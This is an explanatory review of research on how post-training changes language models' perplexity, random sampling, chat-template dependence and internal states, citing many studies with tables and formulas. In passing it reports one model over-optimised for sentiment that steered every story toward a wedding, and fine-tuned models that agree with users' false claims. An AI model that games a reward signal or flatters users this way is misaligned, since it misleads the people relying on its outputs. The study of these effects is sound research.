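*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) measures perplexity for twelve more recent open models on PALOMA, a benchmark with text from many domains. The paper studies a way to make models better at random choices, so it measures each model as its developer released it and again after fine-tuning on requests for random numbers. The table gives some results for the version of the method that trains on sampled answers.

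| Post-trained model | As released | After random-number training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.73 | 19.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.77 | 9.58 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.48 | 29.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.56 | 47.99 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.87 | 24.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.04 | 12.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 103.73 | 70.17 |

These figures don't include any base models, so they don't directly show how much post-training raised perplexity. Larger models in a family normally predict text better, and the Qwen3 models follow this pattern across all five sizes tested. But Gemma-3-12B has nearly twice the perplexity of Gemma-3-1B, so something other than size must have made it worse, probably post-training.

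Comparisons between model families are less exact because their tokenizers differ. But the logarithm of GPT-OSS-20B's perplexity is about twice that of Qwen3-14B. The tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain this, because GPT-OSS's tokens would have to hold about twice as much text on average. Pretraining could also have caused the gap, since Kwon and Zou found that GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about programming and mathematics when the prompt had no topic.

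The random-number training lowered most models' perplexity on ordinary text, and GPT-OSS's by almost a third, even though it contained no ordinary documents. Some of the decline in text prediction therefore seems to come from a general tendency to concentrate probability on a few tokens, which training can weaken. However, the same training made the models less accurate at school mathematics, and GPT-OSS's perplexity remained very high.

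In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared newer base models with their post-trained versions on a specialized kind of text, written transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants (the Psych-201 dataset). The models had to predict each participant's responses, such as which key a person pressed after reading a word. The researchers tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, and in almost every pair the base model assigned higher probability to the participants' actual responses.

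The effect was consistent but small. Binz and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, and statisticians usually call 0.2 small. In Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

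Greater certainty alone can't explain this result, because the post-trained models' first choices matched the participants' responses less often on experiments with a fixed set of options. If post-training had only made the models more certain of the same first choices, those choices would have matched as often as before. The Shannon game gave a similar result on stories, where post-training also changed the ranking of words.

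### Perplexity and usefulness

A model with higher perplexity can still be better at the tasks people want it for. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues trained more than 100 models from scratch, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and controlled every stage of training. Post-training consisted of SFT on mathematics problems and, for some models, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers compared each post-trained model's perplexity on validation text with its accuracy on mathematics, logic, code and common-sense tasks.

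The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was close to zero on every task. Scores that a separate reward model gave the written solutions correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at about 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks. So perplexity is a poor guide to which post-trained model will solve more problems. The result applies to small models trained mainly for mathematics, and the correlation would also be low if the models' perplexities hardly differed.

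The loss still matters to people who use a language model to simulate survey answers, detect unusual text or estimate how likely a sentence is. These uses require accurate probabilities, so the base model is usually the better choice.

### Is the missing template to blame?

Researchers normally measure perplexity on raw documents, without a chat template. A post-trained model might predict a news story badly because it gives too much probability to conversational text, even if it has kept its ability to predict news.

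A surprising first word can't account for much of the gap. If the chat model gave an article's opening word a probability one million times lower than the base model did, the difference in natural-log probability would be 13.8, or about 0.014 per word over 1,000 words. The average gap between the two Llama 2 models in Tjuatja and Neubig's test was 0.34 per word, about 25 times as much.

The model would therefore have to keep predicting a conversation throughout the document. This is possible, because chat replies are often short, and a model could keep predicting an end-of-turn marker at the end of each paragraph. But most of the text that Kwon and Zou's chat models generated without a template was coherent and covered a wide range of subjects, so omitting the template does not usually make a model keep writing as if it were in a chat.

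The further training in Li and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the template is not the whole cause. It should have gotten the RLHF models used to raw documents again, and models tend to learn a new format within a few hundred steps, but the gap remained. West and Potts also found strong concentration when each model had its proper format, though their test involved short answers to requests.

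Binz and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned models on the psychology transcripts with and without each model's default chat template. The models did worse with the template, so the main results come from runs without it. Adding the template therefore did not restore the lost accuracy. But a transcript contains many responses by one person, and if the whole transcript sits inside a user message, the model has to predict text in a position where SFT never trained it to predict.

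Giving the base and chat-trained models the same chat prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the base model may not handle that format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The paper therefore used plain prompts for the base model and acknowledges that its comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

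A fair experiment would measure the same documents in several positions and count only the document's own tokens:

| Position of the document | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The raw document | The raw document |
| Assistant's reply | A templated request for such a document, then the document as the reply | The same request in plain words, then the document |
| User's message | The document inside a templated user turn | A plain label such as "User:", then the document |

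If the gap between the base and post-trained models nearly disappeared when the document was the assistant's reply, the missing template would be the main cause. If the gap stayed about the same wherever the document appeared, post-training would have changed how the model predicts documents regardless of format. The request has to give both models the same information, because a title or topic makes any document easier to predict.

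Two further measurements need no new prompts. Researchers could plot the gap against the position in the document, since a gap that shrinks after the first few hundred tokens would suggest that the model gradually adapts to the raw text. They could also remove the probability that the chat model gives to turn markers and rescale the rest:

p′(token) = p(token) / (1 − p(markers))

If the model gives turn markers a probability of 0.2 at some point in an article and the correct word 0.4, excluding the markers and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the correct word to 0.5. Comparing perplexity before and after this correction would show how much of the loss comes from expecting a turn to end or begin. The correction would not remove the effect of expecting an assistant's style of prose, which would have to be measured with the test that presents the document as a reply.

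## Why would training on conversations change how a model treats other text?

Post-training uses only conversations, but it also changes how a model predicts encyclopedia articles, news and stories. The model uses the same weights for every kind of text, so an adjustment that improves its replies can also shift its other predictions. The usual training objectives do nothing to prevent this.

There are three main explanations. Post-training may overwrite the ability to predict documents. It may leave that ability intact but make the model treat every input as a chat. The model may also have to lose some of the ability in order to write long, coherent replies. Most of the evidence suggests that much of the ability survives, though no experiment has fully recovered it.

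### What the objectives reward

SFT minimises a loss, the model's error on the example replies. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives it in this form:

L(θ) = − E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is the example reply, yₜ is the reply's t-th token, and E is the average over all the example conversations. The masked prompt appears only as context, so the probability the model assigns to it does not affect the loss.

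RLHF maximises a different quantity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used this objective:

J(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

This time the model writes the reply y itself, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. π_θ(y | x) is the reply's probability under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a reference model, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over many replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. If a reply scores 2.0 but is ten times as likely under the model in training as under the reference, and β is 0.1, the objective counts it as 2.0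 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.77.

Both averages run only over chat prompts. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and the 31,000 all came from its customers. The KL penalty compares the model being trained with the SFT model only on replies to those customer prompts, so two models that answered customers identically but predicted Wikipedia completely differently would get the same score. Because the comparison is with the SFT model instead of the base model, the penalty does nothing to reverse any damage from SFT.

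In practice, the model stays fairly close to its starting point because post-training is short. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. But short training doesn't guarantee this, because neither formula has a term that keeps the model's behavior on ordinary documents close to what it was.

The RLHF objective also explains some of the probability concentration in chat models. In theory, the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

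π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives two replies a probability of 50% each, and the reward model scores one of them slightly higher, by 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds become e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, so the model gives the higher-scoring reply more than 99% of the time. The reward model also scores one reply at a time, so it can't reward the variety across replies that a request for a random number calls for.

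### Mixing ordinary documents back in

OpenAI noticed an effect of this kind in 2022. After reinforcement learning, its models did worse than GPT-3, the base model, on several public benchmarks. The InstructGPT paper calls this an "alignment tax" and adds a third term to the objective to reduce it:

γ × E_z [ log π_θ(z) ]

Here z is a text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The term is ordinary next-token prediction, so the model trains on documents while it learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

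The added text reduced the performance losses on every benchmark. The model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, but still did worse on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. People's preferences for its replies hardly changed, though larger models trained with the added text did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

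OpenAI also tried the simpler remedy of raising β, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. Judging from the formulas, this may be because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, whatever its strength or reference model. Only about 18% of those customers' use was question answering or classification.

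The experiment measured benchmark scores, not perplexity, so it is indirect evidence about predicting ordinary text. Its result also has more than one possible explanation. The documents could have stopped the model from overwriting what it knew, or from treating every input as a customer's request. Later research suggests that a small amount of such text can help. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites work in which as little as 1% of pretraining data stabilized fine-tuning.

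### Has the model forgotten?

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If post-training had overwritten the ability to predict documents, no prompt could bring it back, and the model would have to learn it again from a lot of text.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that instruction tuning caused moderate forgetting, less in larger models, and moderate gains on other questions. The paper attributes the gains mostly to better access to old knowledge, because a base model often needs a carefully built prompt to show what it has learned. Some of the losses may come from worse access, if the tuned model's habits stop it from giving an answer it still has.

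*InstructReplay* (2026) trained three chat models further on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs with short answers. On four benchmarks where the models had to write out their answers, scores fell by 35 points on average. On MMLU, which was scored only by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, scores stayed within three points. On one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. The models had learned to give very short replies and lost much of their ability to follow a requested format, but most of their knowledge seemed to remain. This shows that a large fall in performance need not mean a large loss of knowledge, though it is not a direct test of document prediction because the further training was on conversations.

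Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When asked to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution.

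They measured the error with the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σᵢ | pᵢ − qᵢ |

Here pᵢ is how often the model chose option i and qᵢ is how often it should have. Always choosing A when the target is 70/30 gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Over five tasks, eight ways of asking for one choice at a time each had an average distance of at least 0.43, while both ways of asking for a description averaged 0.03.

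This comparison makes the descriptions look better than they are, because the prompt already contained the target and the model could largely copy it. A test on 100 survey questions is more convincing, because the model had to predict how Americans had answered without any figures in the prompt. When asked directly for the distribution, the model gave one at a distance of 0.22 from the real answers. When it instead played 100 different respondents, the distribution of their combined replies was at a distance of 0.46. The model evidently knew more about public opinion than its simulated replies reflected.

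The same study compares base models with their descendants on five sampling tasks:

| Model | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2, after SFT | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2, after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2, after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained further on non-instruction text | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, chat version | 0.540 |

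Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of further tokens, far more than post-training normally uses, and its random choices did not get worse. Further training therefore does not by itself cause the damage. The gap also appeared in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe only SFT, so RLHF can't be the whole cause.

Jang and colleagues then kept the prompt the same and scaled the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version up and down. For OLMo 2, the distance from the target rose from 0.236 with none of the SFT update to 0.317 with all of it, and to 0.410 with 125% of it. A format mismatch can't explain the rise, because the prompt never changed. The result is less helpful for telling whether the model lost knowledge or learned a new habit, because both effects would grow with the size of the update.

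### Treating every input as a chat

A base model has to work out what kind of text it is continuing. A recipe, a court ruling and a forum thread call for different words, and usually nothing labels them. The second explanation, often called implicit inference, is that post-training alters this judgment and leaves the separate abilities mostly intact. With two kinds of text, the idea looks like this:

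p(next | x) = P(chat | x) × p_chat(next | x) + P(document | x) × p_doc(next | x)

P(chat | x) is the weight the model gives to the text x being a chat, and p_chat is its prediction in that case. The other two terms are the equivalents for documents. Post-training involves only chats, so it rewards a higher P(chat | x) and never penalises the model for raising it on a news article. The document prediction p_doc could therefore stay as accurate as before but contribute little to the model's output.

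The simplest version of this explanation is far too weak to account for the gap between Llama 2 and its chat version. Suppose a chat model starts every text by assigning a one-in-a-million probability to its being a document, then updates that probability correctly as the text continues. Each sentence of a news article is strong evidence against a chat, so the probability soon recovers. However long the article is, the total extra loss can't exceed ln(1,000,000), which is the same as the loss from one very surprising first word.

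The model would therefore have to correct itself slowly or not at all. Putting 29% of its probability on chat continuations at every word would produce the whole gap of 0.34 per word, since −ln(1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.34. It is unknown whether chat models do this. The alternative is that post-training has also altered p_doc.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects an existing ability in models small enough to inspect (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). In one task, they built or trained a model to count how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning examples, the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the original one.

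If the constant is 3, a string with two a's always has five b's. The model can learn to count b's from scratch, or it can keep counting a's and add 3. The second solution is wrong for strings outside the fine-tuning set, but it fits the examples and needs very little change. Jain and colleagues found that models usually learned a minimal change like this, which they call a wrapper. They could undo it by removing a few weights or neurons, and a simple formula could still recover the old answer from the model's internal state. After a few steps of training on the original task, the models used the old ability again.

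The paper reports similar results for language models trained on simple children's stories, and cites concurrent work by Kotha and colleagues that also found fine-tuning unlikely to change a model's underlying abilities. All of these wrappers appeared in small models and mostly on artificial tasks, where the old ability was well defined. Predicting arbitrary documents takes many abilities, unlike counting a's, and post-training might wrap some of them and damage others.

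### Turning GPT-OSS back into something like a base model

In August 2025, Jack Morris, a Cornell Tech doctoral student and Meta researcher, applied the same idea to a full-size chat model. He reasoned that if most of what GPT-OSS-20B had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a very small change should make it behave like a base model. His model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, published under the username jxm, describes the method.

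Morris used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's large weight matrices. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W, but the two together contain far fewer adjustable numbers. The narrow dimension, called the rank, was 16. Morris applied corrections only in layers 7, 15 and 23, which gave him about 60 million adjustable numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. He trained them for 1,500 steps of 16 samples each on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, without a chat template. VentureBeat (2025) reports a total of about 20,000 documents and four days of training on eight graphics processors.

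The new model continues text as a base model would. Given a question about the capital of France, it wrote more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound. Given "Why is the sky blue?", it began what reads like a popular science article and then introduced a physicist from Sweden. Morris also got it to reproduce passages from three of the six books he tried, so some memorised text had survived post-training.

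This is good evidence against wholesale forgetting. Twenty thousand web pages are far too few to teach a model English, general knowledge and the conventions of the web from scratch. Most of that must have been in the model already, and the correction made the model use it.

The evidence does not show that Morris fully recovered the original base model. He says he recovered its distribution "with some error" but does not claim to have recovered its weights. He could not compare his model with the original because OpenAI had released only post-trained models, and the model card lists sample outputs but no perplexity figures. According to VentureBeat, the new model sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", and it can still reason through tasks with the original template, though less well.

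The remaining chat behaviour fits the implicit-inference account. Training on web pages changed what the model does by default with unmarked text, but clear signs of a chat still bring back much of the chat behaviour.

Li and colleagues tried to restore RLHF models with further training, but the models still had worse perplexity than their base models. This is compatible with Morris's result, because a model can write convincing web pages and still assign somewhat worse probabilities than its base model would. Jain and colleagues, who quickly revived a model's ability to count, also tested whether an ability returns at all, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison of exact probabilities.

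### Does a good reply need a predictable future?

In 2022, people comparing two of OpenAI's early models noticed that the instruction-trained one, text-davinci-002, kept returning to the same text. When asked "Are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no single answer, while the base model, davinci, gave varied answers. If a user rewrote part of text-davinci-002's reply and let it continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence, sometimes word for word. Its stories showed the same pattern, even in styles that were probably rare in its instruction training. By one account, a different OpenAI model, which had been trained too long for positive sentiment, steered every story towards a wedding party.

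These were informal observations on chosen prompts. Many people at the time blamed RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002 by another method. This is consistent with the Mistral result that SFT alone can narrow the range of a model's outputs.

Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it became diverse. This is unsurprising, because Jang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens were 14 apart in some of their tests on GPT-4o. Temperature divides that difference, and a 70/30 split between the two tokens needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

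Li and colleagues propose that this predictability is useful. They first argue that base models are bad at writing long texts. A prompt almost never settles everything about the text that should follow, so a base model makes many choices by sampling, and any of them can go wrong. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being incoherent, the probability of at least one incoherent token in a 1,000-token reply would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real risk is probably higher, because the model also continues from its own mistakes.

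The argument then turns to planning. Reinforcement learning describes the value of a situation with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + δ × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }

For a language model, s is the text so far, a is a possible next step, R is the reward for that step, and s′ is a text that might result. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the model's choice had no effect on the probabilities of the next text, every step would lead to the same expected future reward and planning would be pointless. The more control the model has over what comes next, the more reward it can earn.

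For example, suppose one way to open an essay always leads to an ending with a reward of 0.8. Another leads to a reward of 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6. A model that maximises reward should always choose the first opening, even though the best essay begins with the second. A model that predicts human essays has to give the second opening the same probability it has among real writers. Li and colleagues think this is why RLHF models repeat the same long passages across replies, since the models can reliably continue well from those passages.

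In a supporting experiment, it was easier to predict an RLHF model's upcoming tokens from its internal state, up to three tokens ahead, than to do the same for a base model. The base model's internal state was also more useful for predicting the RLHF model's text than the RLHF model's was for predicting the base model's text. This suggests that the RLHF model's text covers only part of the range that the base model's does.

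This doesn't yet show that a model must get worse at predicting documents, because it could write predictable replies after the assistant-start marker and still predict news articles with the proper uncertainty. Li and colleagues claim that the model must get worse only "under fixed capacity". If its weights are already fully used, storing a new behaviour and the rule for when to use it must take capacity from something else. A model with spare capacity can do both kinds of prediction, so the trade-off applies to a single reply but not to the model as a whole.

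The evidence that models lack the capacity for both chat and document-like text is weak. If capacity were the limit, larger models should forget less, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* did find this. But in the Shannon game, RLHF did proportionally more damage to the larger Llama 2 model than to the smaller one. Morris brought back document-like text using only 0.3% of his model's parameters, and the chat behaviour partly survived, so both can apparently fit in one set of weights. Mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training also recovered most of the lost benchmark performance with little harm to its replies, though performance on some tasks never fully recovered.

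Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off with a system that switches between a model that predicts and a model that acts. They acknowledge that they tested few models and studied only RLHF.

### When ordinary text damages the chat behaviour

If the training objectives don't preserve a model's behavior on text outside the training data, then training a chat model on plain documents should also harm its ability to follow instructions, since none of the examples require that ability.

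Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem while teaching chat models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They used 150 facts, each written as ten differently worded sentences, and eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. When they first trained on the sentences without a chat template, the models' ability to follow instructions "strongly degraded". They give no figures for this because it was a step in setting up the main experiment.

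They solved this by putting every sentence inside a templated user message and leaving the assistant's turn unused. The models then learned the facts, and their answers to related questions about real diseases and medicines stayed about as accurate as before. This suggests that chat behaviour is tied to the turn structure. Text in the user's position can add knowledge without teaching the model that an assistant writes isolated factual sentences. The researchers also lowered the learning rates in later phases to protect the models, so the template may not fully explain the result.

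An earlier experiment does have figures. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, wanted to teach chat models the contents of new documents before anyone asked questions about them. They compared plain next-token prediction on the raw documents with exercises in the form of a request and a reply, such as filling in a missing phrase. The score was the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions about news articles:

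| Training | All weights adjusted | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.71 | 34.71 |
| Raw documents | 0.2 | 37.19 |
| Fill in a missing token | 35.47 | 28.13 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 35.58 | 38.62 |
| Convert between sentences and lists of facts | 36.83 | 34.32 |

The model lost almost all of its ability to answer after training on raw documents with all its weights free to change. Training on the same documents with LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, did not cause this collapse. Raw documents also caused no collapse in the other six tests, which covered a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a second set of questions, about scientific papers. Each test ran only once, so the single collapse could depend on an unlucky setting.

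Including request-and-reply exercises in training prevented the collapse, much as mixing in pretraining data protected InstructGPT's other abilities. In both cases, the training data included the kind of text on which the model needed to keep its old behaviour.

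## What in the prompt and in the network triggers the chat behaviour?

A chat model has the same weights whether or not the prompt contains a template, so something in the prompt must trigger the chat behaviour. Researchers have looked for the trigger by removing the template piece by piece, and by copying internal states between a model and a further-trained version of it. The dialogue layout seems to matter more than the special tokens. Inside the network, much of the effect of post-training appears at the template's tokens and the last few positions before the reply.

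### Removing the template in steps

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured how much a template narrows a model's replies. They wrote the same request in four forms:

- **Full template:** the model's own chat format, with its special tokens.
- **Fake template:** the same layout, with invented markers in place of the special tokens.
- **Minimal dialogue:** plain text, with "user:" before the request and "assistant:" after it.
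- **Bare instruction:** the request alone.

Five chat models received the full template and the bare instruction on nine tasks. Three of them also received the two intermediate forms on three tasks.

For stories and everyday questions, each model wrote ten replies to each of 512 prompts per dataset. A small separate model turned every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The score is the average distance between two replies to the same prompt:

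D = average over all pairs of [ 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ]

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two replies. The score is 0 if all the replies mean the same thing, and it rises as they diverge. For open requests, such as recommending a book, each model replied 1,024 times and GPT-4o extracted one label from each reply, such as the title. The score was the entropy of those labels:

H = − Σₑ P(e) × log P(e)

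P(e) is the share of replies with the label e. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 4.03 is what 56 equally common titles would give, and 1.49 is what four or five would give. (The paper's formula also divides by the logarithm of the number of labels, which would cap the score at 1. The scores for books are mostly well above 1, so they evidently omit this step.)

| Model | Story completion, template | Story completion, bare | Book titles, template | Book titles, bare |
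|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.49 | 4.03 |
| Tülu-3-8B, SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.30 | 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.29 | 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 2.61 | 4.34 |

The bare instruction gave more varied replies in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Tülu's replies were the most varied with the template on, probably because this version had gone through SFT but not the later training stages, which added much of the probability concentration in West and Potts's experiments.

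The intermediate forms help to separate the effect of the special tokens from that of the layout. Swapping the special tokens for invented ones made the replies only slightly more varied. The minimal dialogue produced more varied replies than either template, but much less varied ones than the bare instruction. Two ordinary labels, without any special tokens, were therefore enough to keep much of the narrowing. Zheng and colleagues had found the same thing in training, where "Question:" and "Answer:" worked as well as a chat template.

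Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the Tülu 3 conversations and varied the prompt again. Picking one of several chat templates at random for each request made the replies more varied than using a single template on four tasks and less varied on five. All the templates had role markers and turns, so changing only the tokens made little difference. Asking for creativity inside the template also helped only slightly. In a test on a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, it raised the story-completion score from 0.20 to 0.23, while the bare instruction scored 0.38.

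More varied replies are not necessarily better, because a model given a bare instruction may drift into some other kind of text, and the distance between embeddings would count that as variety. The table gives the fine-tuned Llama's percentages of correct answers, which show what the template contributes besides uniformity. The last column is for a separate copy of the model that Yun and colleagues trained and tested without any chat formatting.

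| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned, template on | Same model, template off | Trained and tested without a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |

Without its template, the fine-tuned model fell back to roughly the base model's level in mathematics and instruction following, both of which fine-tuning had improved. Its exam score did not change. Its programming score, which fine-tuning had lowered, went back up. In this model the template seems to work much like a switch for the effects of fine-tuning, both gains and losses. The last column shows that the switch does not have to be a chat template, because a model can learn to give the same kind of answer after a bare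 instruction.

### What the weights do and what the template does

If the template were the only trigger, a chat model without it would behave like its base model. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested this by looking for the disclaimer that the model is just an AI and has no feelings. He compared eight base models with their chat versions, running each chat version with and without its template. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, and a language model judged the answers.

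| Condition | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that claim feelings or experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model, template | 53% | 1% |

The change of weights raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 points, and the template raised it by another 17. Claims of experience, however, were most common in chat models without a template. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings with the template on, but wrote about a river of data flowing through it with the template off.

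Maczan also averaged the models' internal states under each condition. The state without a template lay on average 38% of the way from the base model to the templated chat model. He then computed the difference between the internal states of answers with and without a disclaimer, and added it to the internal states of three chat models while they wrote without a template. Their disclaimer rates rose to at least the templated level. Gemma's rose from 52% to 75%, matching its rate with the template. A random change of equal size had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, so the control is unreliable for Qwen.

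### Features that belong to the chat model

A language model processes a prompt in layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but not at later ones. The reply therefore depends on the user's message only through states the model has already computed for the prompt.

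A crosscoder is a tool for comparing these states in two models. It is a small network that learns one shared dictionary of features, and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. A feature might stand for a question about the model's feelings or for a false statement by the user. Each feature has one version for the base model and one for the chat model. The relative length of the two versions shows where the feature belongs:

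Δ = ½ × ( 1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) )

Here d_chat and d_base are the feature's vectors in the chat and base models, and the double bars mean length. If d_base has zero length, Δ is 1 and the feature appears only in the chat model. If the two vectors are equally long, Δ is 0.5.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They showed that the usual training method mislabels many shared features as chat-only, so they used another that largely avoids this error. Of the remaining chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

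To see how much the template tokens matter, they built a hybrid of the two models. At the middle layer, they combined the chat model's states at template tokens with the base model's states everywhere else, then ran the chat model's upper layers on the result. On 512 conversations, the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 near the start of the reply, where base and chat models differ most.

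This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's features at every position, which had removed about 50% of the gap near the start of the reply. The template tokens therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference. Using the hybrid also somewhat exaggerates their effect, because its upper layers come from the chat model anyway. Safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, also relies partly on information the model gathers at these tokens.

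### Exchanging stored states

Activation patching tests whether an internal state causes a behaviour. The researcher runs two models, or one model on two inputs, and copies states at chosen positions from one run into the other. If the behaviour transfers too, the copied states cause it.

For every token it processes, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which attention uses when the model writes further tokens. In a standard model this store, the KV cache, is the only route by which earlier tokens affect later ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three chat models further on twelve narrow tasks, such as always answering in German or filling in a data record. They then copied the stored keys and values between the original and further-trained versions of each model, so that one version processed the prompt and the other wrote the reply.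 They did this in both directions.

The results depended on what the model had learned:

- **Habits of form**, such as answering in German or writing in lower case, mostly moved with the stored states. The original model usually showed the habit when it wrote from the further-trained model's store, and the further-trained model mostly lost it when it wrote from the original's.
- **Tendencies**, such as agreeing with a user's false claims, also moved to a large degree, but often only if the exchange included the last token of the prompt.
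- **Skills**, such as extracting a record or parsing a sentence, mostly stayed with the weights of the model that wrote the reply.

Loos and Eberle also extended the exchange one token at a time and scored how close the reply's probabilities came to each model:

s = D_original / ( D_trained + D_original )

D_original is the average KL divergence from the original model's probabilities, and D_trained is the average KL divergence from the further-trained model's. If D_original is 0.9 and D_trained is 0.1, s is 0.9, which means the output is close to the further-trained model's.

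In Qwen2.5, the score jumped at a few tokens of the system prompt and the template, hardly changed over the user's message, and jumped again at the template tokens before the reply. Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt in this test, still scored between 0.02 and 0.17 for habits and tendencies when the exchange covered everything up to the end of the user's message. Nearly all of the shift came from the nine template tokens that followed.

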